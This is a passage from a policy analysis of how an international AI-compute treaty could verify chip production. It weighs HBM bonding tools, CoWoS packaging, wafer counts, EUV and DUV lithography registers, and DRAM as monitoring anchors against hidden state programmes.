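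MR-MUF may avoid the need for a thermocompression bonder, since a simpler machine could place the dies and an oven could melt the solder, but taller stacks seem to make this harder. When SK hynix went from eight layers to twelve in 2023, the dies had to be 40 percent thinner and tended to warp. The company began briefly heating each die as it joins the stack, which is much of what a thermocompression bonder does. According to a report cited by TrendForce, bonders from the South Korean company Hanmi could be used for both MR-MUF and thermocompression bonding. A secret programme might manage without such bonders if it settled for eight layers, the number in the H100's memory stacks, although SK hynix's description doesn't establish that its own eight-layer production did without them.

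Hybrid bonding joins dies without bumps. A machine places the dies at room temperature, and heating above 200 °C then fuses copper to copper and insulator to insulator. Stacks made this way have 15 to 30 percent lower thermal resistance than TC-NCF stacks, according to Chip Scale Review (2024). But the surfaces must be flat at the atomic scale, which makes good yields hard to reach.

The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that SK hynix has verified hybrid bonding on 12-layer HBM but still finds it too expensive. TrendForce (2026) expects memory makers to introduce it gradually from late 2026 or 2027. A hidden programme would gain little by switching to hybrid bonding, because it would replace one specialised bonder with a more demanding one.

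| Stacking method | What a maker avoids | What it still needs | Cost | Shipped product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonding (TC-NCF) | Nothing (the baseline) | Thermocompression bonder, film | Several steps per die; sensitive to warping | Samsung and Micron HBM |
| Mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF) | Possibly the thermocompression bonder, up to eight layers | Accurate die placement, reflow oven, moulding; heat on each die from twelve layers | Narrow margin for filling the gaps | SK hynix HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E |
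| Hybrid bonding | Micro-bumps and thermocompression bonder | Hybrid bonder, very fine polishing, furnace | High cost, difficult yield | None yet in HBM; foundries use it for other chips |

Few companies supply these machines. For thermocompression bonders, Digital Today names Hanmi, which had almost all of SK hynix's orders, and its newer rival Hanwha Semitech. For hybrid bonders, it names ASMPT and BESI. A monitor could ask all four companies for their customer lists.

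But the number of companies supplying thermocompression bonders can grow quickly, unlike the number of EUV suppliers. SK hynix once depended on Hanmi alone for the bonders it used to make 12-layer HBM3E. TrendForce reports that SK hynix has ordered equipment from ASMPT since 2024 and later agreed to buy twelve thermocompression bonders from Hanwha for 42 billion won, or about $2.5 million each. Micron was considering an order of 20 to 30 from Hanmi, so a small programme might need only a few.

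Bonders also have many legitimate uses. Wallstreetcn reports that Nvidia uses CoWoS for network switch chips and Vera CPUs, so finding a micro-bump bonder in a factory doesn't prove that the factory makes AI chips.

A monitor might learn more from service records, because bonder makers station engineers at their customers' plants. During a dispute with SK hynix, the bonder maker Hanmi withdrew all its engineers from one of SK hynix's HBM lines. A hidden line would probably have to run without such help.

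### Why buyers stayed with CoWoS

The long shortage of CoWoS suggests that packaging methods are not interchangeable. CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that it was still short late in the third quarter of 2026. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei told analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Those customers include some of the richest companies in the world, and they had strong reason to switch to other packaging methods.

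Alternative packaging methods take years to reach a useful scale. Powertech began research on panel-level packaging in 2016 and expects to produce AI chips in volume only in 2027. Its venture with Broadcom, which NDTV reported, may not start production until 2028. EMIB-T should reach volume production between late 2027 and 2028, according to UDN's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量*, a December 2026 article based on industry sources.

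Even then, the main alternative, Intel's EMIB-T, will have much less capacity than CoWoS. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, which relies on Taiwanese press reports, puts TSMC's capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. It puts EMIB-T at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, about a sixth of TSMC's capacity at the end of that year.

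Buyers also want high yields and no delays. TSMC claims yields consistently above 98 percent for packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit, according to TrendForce's overview. A chip designer who moves to a new packaging process risks delays and the loss of good processors and HBM in failed packages. In October 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and then couldn't get enough of it. He indicated that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

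Much of the new capacity also uses the same packaging method, but at other companies. For example, Nvidia's financing for Siliconware pays for more CoWoS lines, and the American assembly company Amkor has taken on work that TSMC didn't have capacity for. This gives a monitor more sites to watch but doesn't change which tools matter.

Some substitution may already have happened, earlier than the announced dates suggest. TrendForce's August article on EMIB-T reports that about $1.3 billion of HBM went to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan fell below $3 billion. Analysts inferred that Intel was packaging chips in Malaysia for customers it shares with TSMC, because they believe no other company there can attach HBM at scale. The inference could be wrong, but tracking HBM shipments is one way to find unfamiliar packaging sites.

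The shortage is also imperfect evidence about packaging because, according to Chen, TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafer capacity was short at the same time. However, Taiwanese press reports suggest that packaging was the tighter of the two. Wei told analysts that he welcomed EMIB-T because extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. UDN's industry sources likewise say that TSMC still makes the leading-edge wafers, whoever does the packaging. So far, buyers have been able to spread packaging among more companies without spreading the production of advanced wafers, much as one would expect from the case for wafers.

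### What a small hidden line could accept

A hidden programme would need far less packaging capacity than Nvidia does. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Wallstreetcn, that the main customers will need about 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. A thousandth of the 2026 figure is about 1,400 wafers a year, or four a day. By simple geometry, around 20 interposers of 2,500 mm² fit on each wafer, so a line of that size could produce up to 28,000 large packages a year before losses. It would not show up in market statistics, and it could operate even during a severe industry-wide shortage of capacity.

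The programme could also copy an old design. TSMC's product page lists a 7 nm GPU from 2019 with four HBM2 stacks, 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth and an interposer no larger than the reticle limit, which therefore needs no stitching. The chip would be slow by 2026 standards, since a single HBM4 stack now delivers about 2 TB/s, but a state that only wanted to escape a treaty limit might accept that and build more of them.

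Poor yields would be a bigger burden. If half the packages failed, the programme would need 2,000 good processor dies and 10,000 HBM stacks to get 1,000 working chips of the H100 type. At a 98 percent yield, it would need about 1,020 dies and 5,100 stacks. Making the extra dies and stacks would use wafer capacity that a monitor may be watching.

Defects cost much less when the maker finds them before attaching the dies. Hu and colleagues describe CoWoS-L as a "chip last" process, in which TSMC completes the interposer first. A secret line using this method could test its interposers and discard many bad ones without losing any processors or memory.

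How quickly a secret line could start is hard to estimate. The commercial schedules probably overstate the time needed, because companies such as Powertech were developing new formats for large volumes and demanding customers. But those companies also had experienced staff and open access to suppliers. TSMC went from a published test package for CoWoS-L in 2023 to volume production in 2024, but it had already been making CoWoS for more than a decade.

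One to three years seems a reasonable guess for a small line using an older method, or closer to one year if the staff came from an existing packaging company. No public test supports a more precise figure.

### Which tools a maker can avoid, and when

Manufacturers can already package chips at large scale without silicon interposer lines. RDL interposers went into volume production in 2023 and CoWoS-L in 2024. A maker using silicon bridges, as CoWoS-L does, would still need small silicon dies from an older fab.

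A small programme could also avoid TSMC's CoWoS plants now, since assembly houses and Intel have comparable methods. Packaging a large share of the world's AI chips elsewhere probably won't be possible until 2028 or later, as TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice until then. If Powertech and TSMC keep to their schedules, it should become possible to package AI chips without wafer-format equipment between mid-2027 and late 2028.

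Bonding tools are much harder to avoid. Every HBM route in production needs a precise bonder to stack the memory and join it to the processor with very fine connections. A maker can switch to another type of bonder or another supplier, but to avoid micro-bump bonding altogether it would have to give up HBM, either by using flip-chip assembly with slower memory or by using a whole advanced wafer for each processor. Flip-chip assembly is available today at any scale, and wafer-scale processors are available at small scale.

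That makes bonding tools the best anchor in packaging, but not a very good one. They cost a few million dollars each, several companies sell them, they have many legitimate uses, and a hidden programme might need only a few. Customer lists from the bonder makers would be easy to collect and might expose a careless programme, but a state could stock up on machines before an agreement took effect or divert some from a declared plant. A monitor would then have to find a small packaging line without the help of purchase records.

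## Logic wafers and EUV lithography as the anchor

Logic wafers and EUV machines are separate candidates for anchoring verification, though people who favor the wafer stage often treat them as one because TSMC uses EUV for nearly all of today's AI processors. Some fabs make logic wafers without EUV. Tracking EUV machines would reveal little about those fabs, but counting wafers would still measure their output. Each candidate therefore has to be judged separately against the four yardsticks.

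### What a wafer count would show

Every method of packaging AI chips uses logic wafers, and packaging failures increase the number needed. A secret programme without a stockpile of logic dies therefore needs new wafers, and can choose only which lithography process to make them with.

That choice determines how many fabs a monitor must cover. The number is very small at the newest nodes. (A node is a process generation, and names such as "5 nm" no longer measure any part of the chip.) Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were at the state of the art. The list is longer one or two nodes back. GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nm, and SMIC makes 7 nm chips. Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report cited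 in 2026 by the US House Select Committee on the CCP.

At any of these fabs, a monitor would begin with wafer starts. Fabs use software to follow each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, so their records can show the date, number of wafers, process and product. Wafers started must equal the sum of wafers finished, scrapped and still on the line. Finished wafers, multiplied by dies per wafer and by yield, should give the number of working dies that the fab ships or stores.

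Inspectors could test these figures in several ways. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines would set an upper bound on its output. That bound would expose an absurd declaration, but not a fab that ran at 80 percent of capacity and reported 70. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* outlines a stricter scheme as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. The fab would report its stocks of AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would check the plant's design and look for undeclared machines and signs of diversion. Monitors would track what enters and leaves the site, and instruments on the production line would take independent measurements.

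In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate continuous fab monitoring, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year. They assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September attacks, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such measures, also classes inspections as deployable now, but describes them as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

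The labour objection is weaker for fabs than for data centres, because there are far fewer fabs. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and uses over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Monitoring a few dozen fabs would need a smaller system. It is harder to say whether that system would detect deliberate deception by a fab. The review cites Miles Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest level of AI auditing, the one designed to detect active deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

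Monitors would also have to draw the site boundary carefully. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, with an automated track that carries wafers between them. The United States restricts exports to one building and treats the other as separate, although for production they form a single clean room. If a treaty listed buildings in the same way, a fab could start wafers in the monitored building and finish them in the other.

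### Telling AI dies from phone chips

A monitor must also know which wafers hold AI processors, since these make up only about an eighth of advanced logic dies. The easiest way to tell is by die size. A wafer of H100s has a little over 60 dies, while a wafer of phone processors, at around 100 mm² each, has about 600. A camera with a resolution too low to show any circuit could count them, which should make the check easier for fabs to accept.

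Size alone would also flag some chips that inspectors aren't looking for. The processor in Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 measures about 750 mm², and some server and network chips are large too. To tell these from AI chips, inspectors would have to look at the circuit pattern. An AI die consists mostly of one computing block repeated many times (144 in the H100), with memory interfaces along its edges, whereas a phone processor mixes different blocks for graphics, the camera, the radio and general computing. The RTX 5090 is harder to distinguish because it also has matrix-multiply circuits, but inspectors could identify it by its memory interface, which isn't designed for HBM.

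These clues work for ordinary commercial designs, but a state could change the design, for example by splitting a processor into several smaller dies, or chiplets, and joining them in the package. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes a similar gap in US export rules. These rules let Chinese designers that the US government has not yet approved use advanced foreign fabs if a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if it omits HBM and stays below other transistor limits. The committee warns that designers can aim just below these limits and still get powerful AI chips.

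Fabs have a mixed record at judging what they print. The committee reports that TSMC made nearly three million chiplets for the Chinese company Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei for its AI processors. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, fabs have struggled to detect customers who misstate the performance of a chip design. The Sophgo deception was mainly about the customer, so a monitor who counted every AI die would still have counted its chiplets. But the case shows that having the design files isn't enough if nobody asks the right questions.

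Photomasks offer a firmer check. A photomask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and Khan notes that each mask belongs to a single chip design. A fab can't print a secret processor without a full set of masks for it. Inspectors could register every mask set, examine the few new ones each month, and compare sample wafers with the registered designs, instead of inspecting millions of dies. But this would expose valuable trade secrets to the inspectors, and negotiators would probably find that harder to settle than the counting.

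### ASML's EUV machines

An EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, puts the price of a machine at $150 million to $400 million and the number of parts at over 100,000. ASML won a 30-year race to build these machines, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, and the first commercial products made with them appeared in 2019.

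There are few enough EUV machines to list them all by serial number. In 2026, ASML counted 314 in use and 26 decommissioned, with none in China, according to a company document described in Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. ASML claims it can automatically detect any machine that stops, behaves abnormally or loses its connection, and that customers can't move one without its help.

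The machines' size makes the claim about moving them credible. IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) reports that the most advanced models weigh 180 tonnes. The Fab visualizations' *There Is No Plan B*, an unsigned online book chapter, describes the delivery of one to Intel's fab in Oregon, starting in December 2023. The delivery took three cargo flights, twenty trucks and about 250 crates, and 250 ASML engineers then spent six months assembling the machine. This source is weak, but its account fits the reported weight.

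Building a hidden EUV fab would therefore produce several warning signs before the first chip. The owner would have to order the machines, build a clean room that could hold them, take delivery, host the engineers who install them, tune the process and wait months for the first wafers. These steps would probably take at least two years, and ASML staff would take part in most of them.

Service records would give further warnings. EUV machines need constant maintenance from ASML engineers, so a monitor could ask the company for these records as well as its customer list. However, ASML's *Our business strategy* reports that local teams solve about 95 percent of field problems without outside help. A state that seized a fab and kept its service staff might therefore run it for some time, at least until it needed spare parts, and a register of machine locations can't prevent that.

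The US government's dispute with ASML in 2026 was an informal test of such a register. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML's leaders whether an EUV machine had reached China. Officials claimed to have evidence that ASML had shipped transport equipment and components for EUV systems to Chinese customers, but they declined to show it and didn't claim to have proof that a machine was in China. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. ASML's list of machines didn't end the suspicion, because the list and the connectivity data both came from the company itself. A treaty monitor would need to visit the machines, read their serial numbers, and check the 26 retired machines, which are a possible source of parts.

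EUV scanners can also help count wafers. A scanner logs each pass of a wafer, and the number of passes limits the number of wafers. If the log shows one million passes in a year and every product has ten EUV layers, the fab can have printed at most 100,000 wafers. If it declared 95,000 starts, it would have to explain the other 50,000 passes, which would be enough for 5,000 wafers, or about 300,000 dies the size of the H100's before defects. Some of the gap might be innocent, because fabs strip and repeat bad exposures and run test wafers.

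The scanner log would reveal extra wafers, but not wafers declared as the wrong product. If a fab declared 1,000 wafers of phone processors and instead printed 1,000 wafers of AI processors with the same number of EUV layers, the number of EUV passes would match the declaration exactly. The number of exposures per wafer would also be about the same, because fabs put several phone dies on one mask to fill the exposure area. Scanner logs are therefore a good cross-check on wafer starts, but to verify the designs, inspectors would have to check which masks the scanner loaded.

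EUV does very well on the second yardstick because it has one supplier, and on the fourth because a substitute machine takes many years to develop. In 2021 Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV tool and thought it might never succeed. In December 2025 Reuters reported, according to IO+, that Chinese scientists had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers. That makes it less likely that China will never succeed, but the forecast of at least a decade could still hold, because Khan warned that a prototype can take years to become a machine with adequate speed and accuracy. A register limited to ASML's sales would miss such a machine, so the monitor would also have to track mirrors, light sources, laser amplifiers, and the people who know how to combine them. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking machines and components as moderately feasible within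 one to three years, which is slower than putting inspectors into fabs.

### Replacing one EUV exposure with several DUV exposures

EUV does much worse on the first yardstick, because DUV multi-patterning lets a maker avoid it. The reason a DUV machine needs several exposures lies in a limit on how fine a pattern light can print:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but can't fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and immersion, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer that raises the aperture to 1.35. Their half-pitch limit is about 36 nm, so lines printed in a single exposure can't repeat more closely than about 72 nm in theory, or about 80 nm in practice. A standard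 EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33 and a theoretical half-pitch limit of about 10 nm.

The finest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm. One EUV exposure can print them, but an immersion machine has to print every second line and then fill the gaps:

1. Engineers split the pattern between two masks, so that the lines on each are 80 nm apart.
2. The fab covers the wafer with a hard film and a light-sensitive coating, exposes the first mask, and etches those lines into the film.
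3. It coats the wafer again, aligns the second mask with the marks already there, and exposes and etches the lines in between.
4. It etches the combined pattern into the layer below.

On a 5 nm chip the finest wires are about 30 nm apart, so the same method needs at least three masks and often four. Another version prints one set of lines, grows a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the original lines, leaving two lines where there was one. It needs fewer precise alignments, but it can only make regular parallel lines, so extra exposures have to cut them to length.

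Each added exposure brings more coating, etching, cleaning and measurement. Fedasiuk and Torres cite more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip, of which a dozen or so are critical layers that need two or four exposures each. By that count, a wafer needs between 92 and 116 exposures, which is 15 to 45 percent more than if every step took one. Their estimate for scanner time is higher, at 1.5 to 2 times as many hours per wafer in Chinese fabs as at TSMC. That could be right for immersion machines alone, because many of the 80 steps are coarse enough for simpler machines.

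Multi-patterning also causes overlay error, the misalignment between one exposure and the next. If the lines and gaps in a 40 nm pattern are each 20 nm wide and the second mask lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps become 16 nm and 24 nm. The narrow gap slows signals and may let two wires touch. Three or four masks can be misaligned in more ways, so a fab needs better machines or must accept more faulty chips.

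Extra manufacturing steps that add defects reduce yield most for large dies. In a common simple model, yield equals e to the power of −(defect density × die area). At 0.1 fatal defects per cm², yield is about 90 percent for a 1 cm² phone processor and about 44 percent for a die the size of the H100's. If extra steps double the defect density, those yields fall to about 82 percent and 20 percent. A maker can recover part of the loss by selling dies with some blocks switched off or by dividing the processor into chiplets, though chiplets make packaging harder.

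DUV is good enough to make a useful AI chip. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on its first 7 nm process, which used no EUV. SMIC has its own 7 nm process and has since added one of roughly 6 nm, according to SemiAnalysis. The evidence that DUV is good enough is weaker at 5 nm. Fedasiuk and Torres's American Enterprise Institute report describes SMIC's 5 nm process as still in development, 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. It takes these figures from a March 2025 news item. If the extra cost is per wafer, each working die would cost several times as much as TSMC's. The House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that China still can't make 5 nm chips at scale.

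### DUV machines already in China

In an April 2026 report arguing for stricter controls on DUV machines, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate what Chinese firms could print with the machines they already have. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, including 129 of the immersion type that multi-patterning needs. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales, so they probably received about 90. At 275 wafers an hour, running nonstop, each machine could make 2.4 million passes a year. From this, they conclude that the 90 machines "could sustain several million 7 nm–class wafer starts".

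That figure is a ceiling. Ninety machines at 2.4 million passes each make 216 million passes, enough for roughly 2.2 million wafers a year at about 100 exposures per wafer. This assumes that no machine ever stops and that all of them print 7 nm chips, although Chinese fabs bought many of them for older products. The 70 percent share may also refer to money rather than the number of machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led industry's capacity, so something other than the number of scanners must be limiting output.

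Their method is more useful for estimating how few machines a secret programme would need. If one immersion machine runs half the time and makes 1.2 million passes a year, it can process 12,000 wafers at 100 passes each. With 60 large dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, that gives 144,000 working dies, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents a year if each die performs like an A100. The fab would need many other machines, including simpler scanners for the coarse layers, but few immersion scanners. China has several hundred immersion scanners, so a DUV register would have to be almost complete to be useful.

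A complete register would be hard to build. In 2021, Khan thought the risk of diversion was low, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the supplier's help to install. Khan knew of no case of diversion in China. In 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP was much less confident. Visits to check on machines in China need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and take place under escort. The committee also cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, then used the machines for 7 nm production.

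The node a scanner is designed for also isn't a reliable guide to the chips it prints. Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC is testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm production. An article title in their notes identifies the scanner as Chinese-made, so even a full list of ASML's customers would leave some machines out.

Service visits could close part of this gap. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and ASML often does this work on site. Its engineers see where a machine is and could report what it is doing. Fedasiuk and Torres want to end this servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would do so and would also ban the export of immersion machines to China, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. Ending the servicing makes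 sense for slowing a rival, but it would remove the people best placed to report on the machines, so members of a treaty that depended on service records would want the visits to continue.

### Going back to older nodes

A maker could also use an older node and print more wafers. Khan estimated how a country's costs would compare if it relied on older nodes rather than 5 nm, then the state of the art.

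| Nodes the country can't use | Lithography tools behind this limit | Cost of the best remaining chips, against 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and finer | EUV | Less than 2 times |
| 16 nm and finer | No single tool; machines for newer transistor designs matter more | 5 times |
| 28 nm and finer | Immersion DUV | 13 times |
| 45 nm and finer | Mostly immersion DUV | 25 times |

The penalty for losing EUV alone is therefore small, and it becomes severe only when a country loses immersion DUV as well. The gaps to the newest chips are wider in 2026, because TSMC now makes chips at 3 nm and 2 nm. But a treaty sets limits in absolute amounts of computing, so a state could break it with chips too uncompetitive to sell well.

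Nvidia's products show how many more wafers the fallback takes. TSMC made the 2017 V100 on its 12 nm process, without EUV, and the 815 mm² die is almost the same size as the H100's. Nvidia lists the V100 at 125 TFLOP/s in FP16, so one H100-equivalent takes about eight V100 dies. A defect-free wafer of V100 dies gives fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, compared with about 20 for the A100 and over 60 for the H100. Some of the difference comes from better design, so a processor designed today for 12 nm would do better than the V100.

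Reaching the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would take about 130 V100s, or a little over two flawless wafers. Large training runs on V100s would be much harder, because eight of them, roughly equivalent to one H100, use about 2,400 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and need many more links between chips. A state that went back to chips like the V100 would have to hide a larger data centre as well as the fab. According to Asia Times, Chinese developers are already stacking AI chips to raise their performance, which reduces the number of separate packages but not the number of wafers.

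### How far each anchor reaches

An EUV register mainly guards against hidden production at 5 nm and finer. There it is the strongest single control in the supply chain, because it covers about 340 machines from one company and a hidden fab would take years to obtain and install new ones. It is also quick to set up. But it does not cover fabs that use DUV to make 7 nm chips, which are powerful enough to break any of the proposed limits. Its reach would shrink further if SMIC reached an acceptable yield at 5 nm or if China turned its EUV prototype into a production machine.

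Verification anchored on wafers has to cover every fab with immersion DUV machines that could print processors, even if the fab declares only 28 nm products. This adds many sites, most of which make ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances. Inspectors could visit most of them rarely and look for signs of conversion to advanced chips. The clearest sign would be a rise in immersion passes per wafer, because printing 7 nm patterns with these machines takes extra exposures. Additional etching machines and new mask sets for large dies would be further signs.

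Hidden fabs with DUV machines are the weakest point of the wafer anchor. A state that already owns hundreds of scanners could hide some before an agreement took effect, and ASML might not notice if other engineers serviced them. An inventory of scanners on the agreement's first day would therefore be as important as the inventory of dies. Even with both inventories, a monitor could rule out secret 5 nm production with much more confidence than secret 7 nm production.

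## DRAM wafers as the anchor

A monitor would learn little about AI chip production from counting DRAM wafer starts. An HBM wafer resembles ordinary memory for much of its time in the fab, fabs can print it without EUV, and a chip designer who accepts slower chips can use other memory. Memory is still an attractive anchor for verification because an AI chip with HBM contains far more memory silicon than processor silicon, and three companies make nearly all HBM. A monitor would learn more by checking wafers later in the fab, when the maker etches connections through the silicon.

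### From memory wafer to HBM stack

A DRAM die stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, in a grid of billions of such cells. HBM dies use the same kind of cell in a different layout, which leaves room for the through-silicon vias (TSVs) that connect the stacked dies. According to Patel, Xie and Bennett's SemiAnalysis report *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025), SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per mm², while one of its DDR4 dies, an older kind of ordinary computer memory, holds 0.296. At those densities a 16-gigabit HBM die takes up 100 mm² and the ordinary die 54 mm². A finished ordinary die has no room for the vias, so a state can't turn a stockpile of computer memory into HBM.

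The steps run in this order, according to ServeTheHome's account of the SK hynix talk and to Patel and colleagues:

1. The fab builds the transistors and capacitors, as it would for any memory.
2. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. An HBM4 part has more than 20,000 TSVs.
3. It adds the metal wiring and forms bumps on the front of the wafer.
4. It fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back away until the copper shows, and forms bumps there too.
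5. It cuts the wafer into dies, stacks them on a base die and tests the finished stack.

The die at the top of each stack has nothing above it, so it needs neither TSVs nor bumps on its back. Standard wafers are 775 µm thick and are ground down so that a whole twelve-layer HBM3E stack fits within 720 µm. Each of the stack's thirteen layers, counting the base die, averages about 55 µm, including the gap for the bumps.

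The base die passes data between the memory and the processor. Memory makers used to produce it themselves, but with HBM4 production is moving to advanced logic processes. TSMC offers base dies on its 12 nm and 5 nm processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory*. Samsung uses its own 4 nm process, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, which covers the company's October earnings call. The newest HBM therefore depends on logic fabs as well as memory fabs.

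### When an HBM wafer becomes recognisable

A monitor with access to the photomasks could identify an HBM wafer before the fab started it. Without the photomasks, the early clues are weak. Die size helps somewhat, but a 16-gigabit HBM die is about as large as an ordinary DRAM die of the same generation with twice the capacity.

The order of the steps suggests that the first clear sign of HBM production is the etching of the TSVs, after the fab has built the memory cells. Bumps on both sides of a thinned wafer are an even clearer sign. Neither is quite proof, because memory makers also put TSVs in some high-capacity server modules, though those need far fewer connections. Before the etching, a monitor on the factory floor would see only commodity DRAM production, which is a large industry. CXMT alone, China's main DRAM maker, could process about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to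 *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

According to the same work, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the vias and the stacks themselves, while in China, assembly houses such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to do this work on CXMT's wafers. A monitor stationed only at CXMT's fabs could therefore miss the steps that best distinguish HBM from other DRAM.

The US export rule on HBM applies at a later stage of production than a monitor would want. As CSIS explains, the rule divides bandwidth by the area of the finished package or stack and bars sales to China above 3.3 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per mm². HBM2E, at 460 GB/s on a base of 110 mm², comes to about 4.2 and is over the limit. The measure does not apply to a loose DRAM die. If treaty negotiators copied this definition, HBM would enter the records only after stacking, and a factory could ship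 processed wafers to a hidden stacking line without breaking that rule.

Base dies could help with counting stacks, because every stack has exactly one. A monitor at TSMC's or Samsung's logic fabs could compare the number of working HBM4 base dies with the number of stacks that memory makers declare. If a fab shipped 100,000 base dies to a memory maker that reported 80,000 stacks, the other 20,000 would have to be accounted for as failures or stock. This check wouldn't cover older kinds of HBM whose base dies come from the memory makers.

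### Three makers and a shortage

HBM production is much more concentrated than DRAM production. The table gives revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Maker | Share of HBM | Share of all DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 25% |
| Samsung | 33% | 38% |
| Micron | 18% | 24% |
| CXMT | None listed | 10% |
| Nanya and others | None listed | 3% |

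These shares can move fast. A year earlier, Samsung had 15 percent of HBM and CXMT had 4 percent of DRAM. The important change for a monitor would be the entry of a fourth serious HBM maker, and CXMT is the most likely candidate.

HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the current ordinary memory, for the same capacity, according to Micron figures reported in ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The area taken up by vias accounts for part of the gap, and packaging and manufacturing complexity account for the rest. S&P Global (2026), summarising remarks by a Micron executive, reports that the ratio is above three and rises with each generation. According to TrendForce, memory makes up roughly 90 percent of the silicon area in a package with two GPUs and eight twelve-layer HBM4 stacks.

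HBM supply looked less tight at the start of 2026 than at the end. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reported that supply and demand were converging because chip designers had delayed upgrades and built up inventory. HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices surged, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026).

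By June, Micron could meet only between half and two-thirds of customer demand for HBM (The Next Web, 2026). In October, SK hynix said it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*, 2026). Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM and expected the memory market to stay tight through 2028 (Khaleej Times, *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns*, 2026). Memory makers profit when buyers believe supply is scarce, but customers believe it enough to have put down $22 billion in deposits at Micron alone.

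A shortage can help a monitor detect diversion. When every stack has a waiting buyer, a maker that diverts some must deliver fewer to a customer, whose delivery records should show the shortfall.

### AI chips without HBM

A chip designer can avoid HBM altogether. The cost is mostly in bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second:

bandwidth = number of data lines × speed of each line

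At 8 gigabits per second per line, the 2,048 lines of an HBM4 stack deliver about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Graphics memory (GDDR) uses fewer, faster lines, which an ordinary circuit board can carry. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 has 512 lines at 28 gigabits per second each, so the whole card gets 1.8 TB/s, a little less than one HBM4 stack. Mobile memory (LPDDR) is slower and cheaper, and offers large capacity. The last option is SRAM on the processor itself, which is very fast but takes up a lot of space.

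The table compares chips of each kind with two HBM designs. The bandwidth for Rubin is Nvidia's current figure, down from 22 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). The other bandwidths are the makers' specifications. The last column assumes a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, fill 60 GB.

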